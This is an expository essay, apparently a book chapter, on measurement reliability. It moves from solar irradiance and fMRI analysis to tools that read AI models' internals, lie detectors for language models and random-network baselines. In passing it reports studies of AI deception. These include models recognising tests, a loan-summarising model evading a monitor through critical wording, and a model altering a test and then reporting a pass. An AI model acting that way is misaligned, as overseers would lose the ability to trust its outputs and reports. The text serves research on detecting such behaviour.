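Researchers resolved a similar disagreement about *total solar irradiance*, the power that sunlight delivers to one square metre facing the Sun, above the atmosphere and at the Earth's average distance. The atmosphere absorbs a varying amount of the light, so accurate measurements have to come from space.

The satellite instruments measure solar irradiance with a small blackened cavity that sunlight warms. A shutter then blocks the light, and an electric heater supplies the power needed to keep the cavity at the same temperature. Dividing that power by the area of the opening that admits the light gives the irradiance. From 1978 onwards, these instruments returned values from about 1,365 to 1,372 watts per square metre. They tracked changes in irradiance over the Sun's eleven-year cycle well, since that needs only a stable instrument. By the 1990s most researchers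 accepted a level near 1,365 or 1,366.

In 2003 NASA launched the Total Irradiance Monitor, which read about 1,361. Its stated uncertainty was half a watt, so either it or the older instruments had to be wrong by far more than their makers claimed. The discrepancy mattered for climate science. The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that catches sunlight, and the planet reflects about 30 per cent of the light, so an error of 4.6 watts per square metre becomes

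4.6 × 0.7 / 4 = 0.8 watts per square metre

averaged over the planet. The whole imbalance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it emits, which drives global warming, is of about the same size.

The cause was the order of two openings. In most of the older instruments, a wide opening at the front let in a broad beam, and a small, precisely measured opening further back admitted the part to be measured. Some of the surplus light scattered off the inside of the instrument and reached the cavity, which made the Sun seem too bright. The new instrument had its small opening at the front, which kept the surplus light out.

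Researchers in Colorado built a facility that shines a beam as strong as sunlight into an instrument in a vacuum and measures the same beam with a *cryogenic radiometer*. This also compares the heat of light with electrical heat, but at temperatures so low that stray heat causes much smaller errors. The older instruments were in orbit, so the researchers tested ground copies and spares, and found that scattered light did make some of them read too high. In *A new, lower value of total solar irradiance* (2011), Greg Kopp and Judith Lean combined these tests with the satellite data and put the irradiance at the 2008 solar minimum at 1,360.8 ± 0.5, instead of the accepted 1,365.4 ± 1.3. PREMOS, a European instrument tested at the facility before its launch in 2010, also read about 1,361.

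Most of the older instruments had agreed more closely with one another than with the new one. Rejecting the outlier in 2003 would have discarded the best measurement.

The older instruments were partly traceable, because their makers had calibrated the heater, the cavity and the area of the opening separately against good standards. Scattered light, however, appears only when a full beam enters the assembled instrument, so calibrating the parts could not reveal it. The Colorado facility added a test of the whole instrument against a known beam. Physicists who measure G can also trace their masses, lengths and angles to standards, but they have no known gravitational constant against which to test the assembled balance.

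Launch and years of sunlight can change an instrument after it has been calibrated on the ground. The European Space Agency's TRUTHS mission is meant to carry a cryogenic radiometer into orbit, use it to calibrate the satellite's other instruments, and let other satellites calibrate themselves by viewing the same ground. The agency's members first funded its development in 2019 and aimed for a launch around 2030, so it is not yet in orbit. Chinese researchers have proposed a similar mission called LIBRA. NASA's CLARREO Pathfinder, an instrument for the International Space Station, compares light reflected from the Earth with direct sunlight and has no cryogenic radiometer. Its target uncertainty is 0.3 per cent.

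### Seventy analyses of the same brain scans

In a key comparison, laboratories circulate an object and each makes its own measurements of it. In a round-robin of analysis, every team analyzes the same measurements, so the test can isolate errors that come from analysts' choices. Teams auditing the same AI model could be tested this way.

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same functional MRI scans of 108 people. During the scans, these people accepted or rejected gambles with an even chance of winning one amount or losing another. Half of them saw possible wins about twice as large as the possible losses, and the other half saw wins and losses over the same range.

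The organisers wrote nine hypotheses in advance about whether activity in particular brain regions varied with the size of the possible win or loss. Each team had up to 100 days to analyse the data with its usual method, then answered yes or no to each hypothesis. Each team also submitted a description of its method and its statistical brain maps, before and after applying a significance threshold. No two teams used exactly the same method.

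| Hypothesis | Teams answering yes, wins twice as large | Teams answering yes, equal ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with possible wins | 37.1% | 21.4% |
| Activity in the ventral striatum rises with possible wins | 22.9% | 32.9% |
| Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex falls with possible losses | 84.3% | 32.9% |
| Activity in the amygdala rises with possible losses | 5.7% | 5.7% |

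The ninth hypothesis, that the amygdala responds more strongly to losses in the group with equal ranges, also had support from 5.7 per cent of teams. Across the nine hypotheses, an average of a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority. These shares imply that two teams picked at random would disagree on between two and three of the hypotheses on average. A reader of an ordinary article sees only one team's answer and cannot tell that another competent team might have reached the opposite one. This is another example of dark uncertainty, because a team's p-value accounts for noise in the scans but not for the other methods the team could have used.

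Before thresholding, most teams' maps for a given hypothesis were strongly correlated, even when the teams reached different conclusions. On two hypotheses, a small group of teams had maps that were negatively correlated with the rest, partly because of how they had set up their statistical models. When the organisers combined the maps in a meta-analysis, they found consistent activity across teams, including in the regions predicted by four of the hypotheses. Only one of those four had been endorsed by most teams.

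Much of the disagreement therefore came from turning a map into a yes-or-no answer. If the threshold is 3.0, two teams that get 2.9 and 3.1 in the same place will give opposite answers from nearly identical measurements. Teams with smoother maps answered yes more often, as did teams that used one popular software package rather than another. The answers also depended on how a team corrected for multiple tests and where it drew the boundary of a region such as the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which has no agreed edge. When researchers publish their maps before thresholding, others can see where the measurements agree even if the yes-or-no answers differ.

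The agreement between maps is weaker evidence about brains than about analysis. All 70 teams used scans of the same 108 people from the same scanner, so a quirk of that sample or a fault in the scans would appear in every map, and only new scans could reveal it. The organisers also didn't know the right answers, whereas the organisers of the tractography challenge did, because they had built their phantom. An answer that 84 per cent of teams gave may still be wrong, and the 94 per cent that found nothing in the amygdala may have missed a real effect too small to detect in 108 people.

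### When everyone agrees on the wrong value

Physical constants offer a rare chance to check past consensus, because later measurements are often so much better that they can serve as the truth. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff took old measurements and recommended values with their stated errors, and counted how often the later value fell outside the range that should have contained it 98 per cent of the time. This happened considerably more often than the expected 2 per cent, both for single experiments and for the values that expert committees recommended.

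The speed of light is an uncomfortable example. In 1929 Raymond Birge, who later devised the ratio, recommended 299,796 kilometres per second, with an error of 4. Experiments over the next decade gave lower values, some by timing light with a rotating mirror in a mile-long vacuum tube and others by using fast electrical shutters. In 1941 Birge lowered the value to 299,776, again with an error of 4, and wrote that it had finally settled down. Microwave and radar measurements soon after the war gave higher values, and the accepted value is now 299,792.458. Birge had replaced a value that was correct to within its stated error with one that was wrong by four times its stated error.

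The experiments behind the 1941 value agreed with one another well within their stated errors, so their Birge ratio was below 1. A ratio of 3 shows that the stated errors leave out some uncertainty, but a ratio can also be low because every laboratory made the same mistake, or because each stopped looking for mistakes once its result matched the others. Henrion and Fischhoff thought the second explanation might account for some of the overconfidence. Physicists search hard for errors when they get an unexpected value but tend to publish when they get the expected one. A sealed envelope like NIST's removes the temptation to stop early, because nobody knows which value they have until the search is over.

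Laboratories still underestimate their uncertainties. For its 2022 values, CODATA had to multiply by 2.5 the uncertainties of the measurements used to determine the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. One reason was that a new experiment in Paris disagreed with a similar one in California. While building its improved apparatus, the Paris group had also found significant systematic errors in its earlier measurement that it could no longer correct.

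## What tools that read an AI model's internals claim to measure

A language model is a program that continues text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model computes thousands of numbers, called *activations*, in each of several dozen layers, with each layer using the results of earlier ones. Engineers can record all the activations, but the numbers have no obvious meaning, so people who audit models for safety need instruments to interpret them.

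Auditors mostly judge a model by what it writes, which is enough for many faults. If a chatbot flatters its users, testers can count how often it does so and retrain it. But outputs reveal less about how a model reached its answer. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while one computes the answer soundly and the other relies on a shortcut that will fail on unfamiliar inputs.

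Outputs can also mislead if a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) argues that a model which keeps up a false story across many situations probably has to represent the truth it is concealing. A tool could then find that representation even if the output showed no sign of deception. This is plausible for elaborate deception, but the team accepts that a model could learn to answer "no" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend), and a reflex might not involve any such representation.

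### Four kinds of tool

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes activations from one place in a model and returns a score for one property. To build a deception probe, researchers record activations for answers that they have already labelled honest or deceptive, then find the weights that best separate the two groups. For a linear probe, the score is

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

where each h is an activation and each w a learned weight. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which is why researchers talk about a "deception direction". People use probes to support claims that the activations contain some piece of information.

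Turning the score into a yes or no requires a threshold, and a mistake in setting it can change the results a lot. One deception probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers at a 1 per cent false alarm rate, according to its developers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

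A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, which it learns during training. Training rewards it for rebuilding the original activations accurately from few items, so nothing guarantees that an item will mean anything to a human. People, or other models, name the items afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them most. An item that responds to Dallas, Houston and the Alamo might be named "Texas", and researchers might then say that the model is representing Texas whenever the item is active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) notes that a name is usually accepted if it predicts when the item will be active. A name can predict this even if it describes something that merely tends to accompany the real trigger.

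A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in a few phrases of English. One network writes the description and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Engineers train the pair to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, and measure success as

share of variance recovered = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations / error of always guessing the average activation)

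with both errors squared and averaged. For three Claude models the share was about 0.6 to 0.8. Auditors use the descriptions as evidence of what a model is privately computing. According to Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, researchers used them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where it appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer had mentioned.

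Such descriptions often contain false statements, and a high score does not rule these out. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does, much as the number on a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it. Bazzani and Mossing's experiments support this concern. As training continued, the rebuilt activations kept improving, but the descriptions mentioned plausible methods by which the model had solved mathematics problems less often.

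A *causal intervention* changes some activations while a model is running and records what happens to the output. In a 2025 experiment that Šekrst and Geld discuss, researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they suppressed an internal feature they had named "Texas" and substituted one for California, it answered "Sacramento". This supports the claim that the model uses the feature to reach its answer. It is a good test because the predicted change would not have happened if the claim were wrong.

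### From predicting a label to intending to deceive

The claims that people base on these tools differ greatly in how well anyone has defined the measurand.

| Claim | What would make it true | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This direction predicts the label | Scores match the labels on new examples | The direction may follow something that usually accompanies the label |
| The model uses this feature | Changing the feature changes the output as expected | The feature may have the wrong name, or do several jobs |
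| The model believes this | Disputed: an internal representation, or a pattern of behaviour | Other states may produce the same evidence |
| The model intends to deceive | It acts in order to give someone a false belief | Nobody has an agreed set of examples to test against |

Even an intervention may not show what a feature represents. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. Researchers find a neuron that makes the system choose the masculine form. If the neuron detects doctors, the system is assuming gender from a profession, which is a bias, but if the neuron detects men, the system is doing nothing wrong. Both explanations fit the training data, and switching the neuron off would have the same effect either way. Only sentences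 about a man who isn't a doctor, such as a male nurse, or a doctor who isn't a man can show which explanation is right. Lee and colleagues add that in real models an intervention often affects several behaviours, or works on one input and fails on a similar one.

Claims about belief are harder to test because people disagree about what a belief is. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one predicts its behaviour. Other philosophers require an internal structure that represents what the system believes. These definitions give a tool different things to measure. An activation might be direct evidence of a representation, but a pattern of behaviour shows up only over many situations.

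The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that a model knew it was being tested. To check this, the autoencoder's developers compared tests with real use, pushed the model's activations towards and away from awareness of testing, and made the prompts more realistic. The measure of awareness changed as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but object that a state that responded only to artificial wording or benchmark formatting would have produced the same results. Their objection is sound, but researchers could test it by putting artificial wording into real tasks and natural wording into tests.

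If a belief is a pattern of behaviour, a reading must also contain information about what the model would do in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which several tools, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little such information. Alternatively, the tools may fail to detect information that is there.

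### Why nobody has confident labels for deception

A claim about intent to deceive needs even more support, because it involves a goal as well as a belief. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need cases they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have such cases, for three reasons.

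Behaviour that deceives others may be a conditioned reflex. A stick insect fools predators without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player expects the opponent to believe. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, reflex is the better explanation.

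Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications for a second model to judge. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned this, or just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the task was so narrow, but say that further investigation is needed to tell.

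Role-play also makes labels doubtful. One prompt in MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who must reassure the President about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave false assurances, but it also described its own ramrod-straight posture and unwavering gaze, as if writing a story. MASK's rules would count the answer as dishonest, but a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue is not deceiving the reader. When researchers asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, most rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. The question itself may have made the models more suspicious, so their ratings are weaker evidence than Gemini's description of its posture and gaze.

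The third difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a model's belief in a neutral conversation, then count the model as lying if it contradicts that belief under pressure. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then maintained that it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, and models playing MASK characters almost always stopped when told that they could stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie.

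*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) later showed how much these problems affect actual labels. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples by asking models questions neutrally and then under pressure. When a second model reviewed the labels with full information, it changed about a quarter of them. The researchers then trained models to detect their own lies. On the kinds of lie used in training, the detectors had a 95 per cent chance of scoring a random lie above a random honest answer, where guessing would give 50. On new kinds of lie, the figure fell to between 70 and 75. Detectors did better when the new lies resembled those in training, as with two kinds of feigned inability, which suggests that they had learned the form of each setting. Hopkins and colleagues think faulty labels may be part of the reason, since a detector trained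 on role-play may learn to spot a change of character.

### Five attempts to get around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds, and think that all of them help but none is enough.

One approach is to look for *known falsehoods*, statements the model believes are untrue, regardless of intent. These are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a statement made in character counts. Hopkins and colleagues mention that this approach also has a gap, because a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false.

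Labels for testing a deception detector can also come from the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. If a model writes that it will mislead the user, the label is fairly reliable. But a detector tested only on such cases may be responding to words about deception, and would then miss a model that deceived without writing its plan down. Current models have difficulty carrying out complicated deception without written reasoning, but these labels may become less useful if that changes.

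Researchers can also train a belief or a habit of lying into a model. But training directly shapes what a model does, so researchers still have to check, by the same methods as before, whether it also believes what they intended. In 2024 Anthropic found that simple probes could detect when models with a planted trigger were about to misbehave, but left open whether this would work for deception that arose naturally. Smith and colleagues doubt that such models are strategic. If researchers also train a model to deny its belief, they have to look for the belief's other effects. For example, a model that denies believing its user is a woman might still choose feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French.

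The fourth workaround is to study models that carry out long tasks with real tools, because their actions can contradict what they say. A model that alters a test and then reports passing it gives better evidence of deception than one that gives two different answers. But such cases have many possible explanations, and current models may not be deceiving strategically in them.

Finally, detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, but they object that nobody could show it without labelled cases of strategic lying, and a developer would want that evidence before halting a release because of a detector's reading.

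Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a circularity that affects several of these workarounds. Showing that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies they can detect in some other way. This resembles the experimenter's regress in the search for gravitational waves. Testing can still be useful, because a detector that fails on these easier lies is unlikely to be reliable on harder ones. But passing would be little evidence that it can detect lies that researchers have no other way to identify.

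### How good a detector has to be

Some researchers are more hopeful, partly because their goal is more modest. Kretschmar and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark around lies instead of strategic deception. Researchers can be fairly sure what a model believes about a plain fact, such as the capital of France, by asking about it in many wordings and contexts. Smith and colleagues agree that consistent answers are often good evidence, but point out that questioning may fail in exactly the conversation where the model is keeping up a lie.

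Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among many, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying specifically. For that purpose, researchers can label what a model did without determining what it believed. The strong hope is that detectors will support confident claims about beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95 per cent chance that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach, because three detectors that did not use the chain of thought fell to scores between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to lie (0.50 is equivalent to guessing).

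FAR.AI's Deception Team is more optimistic about tools that read internals. A probe doesn't require a second model capable enough to catch the first, and it has no goals that might lead it to collude. These are advantages over using one model to monitor another, but the labels needed to validate a probe are still missing. Researchers seem to accept this. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that about 25 researchers agreed almost unanimously that anyone working on deception detectors must explain how they establish ground truth. They also wanted them to specify what the detector is looking for, such as intent or known falsehoods. Smith and colleagues do not think establishing ground truth is hopeless, since biologists have identified strategic deception in some animals.

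An animal's beliefs are in some respects easier to infer than a language model's. If someone knows two of the three things, what an animal believes, what it wants and what it does, they can often infer the third. A dog that wants food and walks to an empty cupboard probably believes the cupboard contains food. Nobody knows what a language model wants, if anything, so both its beliefs and its desires are uncertain. Its apparent beliefs also change easily with the prompt, and in an ordinary conversation it can act only by producing more text.

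### A model compared with a brain

A language model's internal activity is far easier to measure than a brain's. An fMRI scanner detects neural activity indirectly, through delayed changes in blood oxygen, whereas an auditor can read every number the model computes. Running the same text again gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. The auditor can copy the model, delete one sentence from the prompt and compare the two runs, with no memory of the first affecting the second. The auditor can also change a single activation without changing any others, which no surgeon can do with neurons.

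Some familiar reliability checks are less informative for these tools. If a probe gives the same score twice for the same text, that shows only that the computer repeated the same calculation. A useful test of reliability has to vary something that should not affect the score, such as the wording of the question or the sample of examples used to train the probe.

Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, proposes a test of this kind for any instrument that learns from data. The test is whether instruments trained by the same legitimate procedure agree, which Žliobaitė calls *measurement stability*. Two thermometers with learned calibrations might each pass the usual accuracy tests and still disagree in a way that depends on the temperature, in which case they would not be measuring quite the same thing. Measurement stability is close to Regnault's comparability for air thermometers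 and has the same limit, because instruments that learned the same mistake would agree.

The larger difficulty is deciding what to measure inside a model. Neuroscientists also argue about how groups of neurons work together, but they can see a neuron under a microscope. In a language model, a single number seems to help represent many concepts, so researchers look for features spread across many numbers, and they have no agreed definition of a feature. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the text used to train it. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers had found using chat conversations, but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Results also depend on which layer a tool reads. For several models trained to keep a word secret, Bazzani and Mossing found that their tool revealed the word more reliably from an early layer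 than from the layer on which they had trained the tool.

Several explanations may also fit the same computation. The "Texas" feature came from a simpler replacement network that researchers trained to imitate the Claude model, and two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal workings. The intervention provides some evidence because its effect appeared in the original model, but the feature itself is part of the replacement network. Training can also change a model, on purpose or by accident, so that a tool no longer detects something it used to detect.

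Finally, even with complete access to a model's internals, there may be no single feature to find. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could notice the pattern and prepare for it. But the program may choose each move by searching possible continuations, without any internal feature that represents a discovered attack. If a model's deception worked the same way, a probe might have nothing consistent to detect, even with perfect labels.

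## Blank tests of AI interpretability tools

Even without reliable labels for deception, researchers can check what a tool reports when there is nothing to find. A network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, start out random, so an untrained network has learned nothing about grammar, sentiment or lying. If a tool finds a "sentiment feature" in such a network, it can produce that result without any learning behind it, much as a standard fMRI analysis found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.

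Researchers apply the tool to the trained network and then, with the same settings, to a blank. They count only the excess over the blank as evidence. The faults this test can expose depend on the type of blank used.

| Blank | What researchers randomise | What a high score on the blank means |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | The weights of the model under study | The tool can get its result from the input text or the network's general design |
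| Shuffled labels | Which examples count as positive | The tool can fit arbitrary labels |
| Partly frozen tool | A part of the tool itself, which then stays fixed | The result does not depend on what that part is supposed to learn |

Interpretability researchers have used blank tests since at least 2018, when Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks' weights and found that some saliency maps still looked plausible. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, which give words arbitrary labels to show how much a probe can memorise.

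### Sentiment in an untrained network

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, fed 300 sentences from film reviews into the language model BERT with random weights. They averaged each sentence's activations and looked for correlations with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. They deliberately ran many tests without correcting for the number, and they concede that a correction would remove these results. But a simple probe also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences it had not been trained on.

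This happens because an untrained network scrambles its input without erasing it. "Wonderful" and "dreadful" produce different random numbers, and each word produces similar numbers whenever it appears, so a probe can learn which numbers go with praise. The probe has correctly detected information in the text, but people usually cite probe results as evidence of what the network has learned to compute.

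Shuffling the labels would not expose this mistake. With random labels, the numbers for "wonderful" no longer predict the label, so the probe does no better than chance on new sentences and the original result looks sound. Only running the probe on a random network shows that it doesn't need a trained one.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose a test that compares the trained network with many random ones:

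p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one of them matches the trained network, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095, and the result is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

They applied the test to three kinds of probe. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only the middle layers passed. The third probe used a small model called Pythia to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For this test, the random networks kept the trained *embeddings*, the numbers that stand for each token before the first layer. The embeddings already contained some geographic information, but the final layers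 of the trained model still did better than the random networks.

BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, but with only 20 random networks, a layer had to outperform all of them to pass. Correcting for tests on 12 layers would require a p of about 0.004, and therefore at least 239 random networks. The test removed the evidence from this probe, which had looked strong only because the researchers first compared it with guessing.

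Some tools do pass blank tests. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a method for finding features in individual activations. On untrained versions of two models, the method found none of the 175 features sought, and on a third it found 11. However, these figures come from only one random network per model, and a single draw can mislead. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), the researchers switched off randomly chosen parts of a model as a control. Their first random choice raised the tracked score from 4 to 36 per cent, while eight further choices gave an average of 8 per cent. In another model, the first choice was typical.

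### When several explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues consider the random-network test a minimal requirement. They are more concerned that many questions about a network's internals are *non-identifiable*, meaning several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.

Suppose a hall light comes on when either of two motion sensors detects someone, and both sensors face the same door. An electrician disconnects the left sensor, sees that the light still works, and concludes that the right one controls it. Another electrician disconnects the right sensor and concludes that the left one does. Both explanations correctly predict when the light will come on. They are also equally simple, since each involves a single sensor, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them.

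Méloux and colleagues work through a tiny network with this structure. Its input X is 0 or 1, two internal components copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

Researchers often test a *circuit*, a set of components thought to produce some behaviour, by switching off everything else and checking that the output stays the same. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass this test. Researchers can distinguish them by forcing A to 1 while X is 0. The real output becomes 1, but {B} predicts 0, which rules it out. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving {A, B}.

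This worked because the researchers had designed the network and knew which components to force. In a large model, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that tell them apart is an unsolved problem. Until it is solved, the researchers recommend reporting all the explanations that fit. Comparison with random networks would not help choose among them, since an explanation can fit the trained network better than any random one and still be one of several that fit.

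They also call non-identifiability the common root of the field's failures, which goes further than their demonstration. They attribute the film-review result to missing corrections and to measuring something other than what the claim was about. The argument is stronger for circuits, and for sparse autoencoders, where many dictionaries may reconstruct the same activations.

### Sparse autoencoders with known features

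In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and found the dictionary items about as interpretable as those from trained models. A later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits this finding to "many settings" and recommends also measuring how abstract the items are. That seems sensible because an item that responds to a single word is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything.

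Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100-dimensional space, and mixed about 20 at a time to make artificial activations. They then trained four autoencoder designs on these activations, with the dictionary size and the number of active items set to the correct values.

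When all the features were equally common, the TopK design, which allows exactly 20 active items for each input, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs, which limit activity less strictly, recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200 features. Yet those three designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations, a score researchers would normally consider fairly good.

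In real models some features are much rarer than others, so the team also tried features that appeared in anywhere from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. TopK now recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a particular concern for an auditor looking for something a model seldom does, such as sabotage.

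All four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance in this setting, although TopK had found about five times as many true features as the others. Autoencoders that find different features can get the same score because, with 3,200 directions available in only 100 dimensions, they can approximate an activation by combining the wrong ones.

The experiment therefore counts against both the score and the tools. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the features could be recovered in the easy setting, so the other designs failed at a task that was possible. The artificial features were also independent of one another, whereas real ones probably aren't, and Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to be harder still.

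### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for the other half of the study Korznikov and colleagues used blanks. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each item is active, and a decoder, which stores the direction that each item adds to the activations. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, along with blank versions in which one of these parts stayed at or near its random starting values. If the usual scores reflect learned features, the ordinary versions should score much higher than the blanks.

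Besides explained variance, they used three kinds of score. For the interpretability score, one language model describes an item from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it. Probing picks the single item that best indicates a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it does so. Editing changes one fact, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan, and checks that other facts, such as Parisians speaking French, stay the same.

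The best frozen version scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained version. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing. Guessing would score 0.50 on the first two tests, so the version with random parts achieved about nine-tenths of the trained version's advantage over guessing. The probing result is less surprising given that the dictionary had 73,728 items, because in a search that large, some items will match a concept by chance.

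The comparison is less close than these figures suggest, because they take whichever frozen version did best on each score. The full results for BatchTopK show that no single version kept up on everything:

| | Fully trained | Directions kept near random start | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
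| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The trained versions were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. The comparisons covered two models and several designs.

The version that did best on editing is also not a pure blank. Its directions could move as long as their cosine with the starting direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can be written as

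0.8 × random start + 0.6 × learned part

because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If the learned part points exactly at a true feature, the whole direction has a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary feature, which is correct but leaves room for a good deal of learning. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the learned part to 0.31. Editing then fell only to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64, so learned directions cannot explain most of the performance.

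The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at a later layer of Gemma and in a larger model, Llama-3-8B. One frozen version in Llama explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it still scored 0.485. Near-ties between frozen and trained autoencoders in these cases are uninformative, because the trained ones scored barely better than an edit that did nothing.

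These results are mainly evidence against the metrics. If a score barely changes when researchers randomise the part that is supposed to learn features, a high score is weak evidence that the tool has learned them. The trained autoencoders may still have found something real, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their conclusion that TopK's advantage disappears on real models is doubtful because it relies on the same metrics they had just shown to be unreliable. They base it on frozen versions of TopK scoring nearly as well as the trained one.

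Later work has used the random baselines and tried to improve the metrics. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), trained autoencoders rebuilt activations better than versions with random directions while using fewer active items, so they were clearly ahead on at least those two measures combined. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audited the metrics and found that the most reliable was a form of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual 5. Rerunning the frozen versions on that test would help show whether the earlier near-tie came from the tools or from a weak benchmark.

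### When a low reading cannot show absence

Auditors can also wrongly conclude from a low reading that a model lacks some harmful feature. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a case where this nearly happened.

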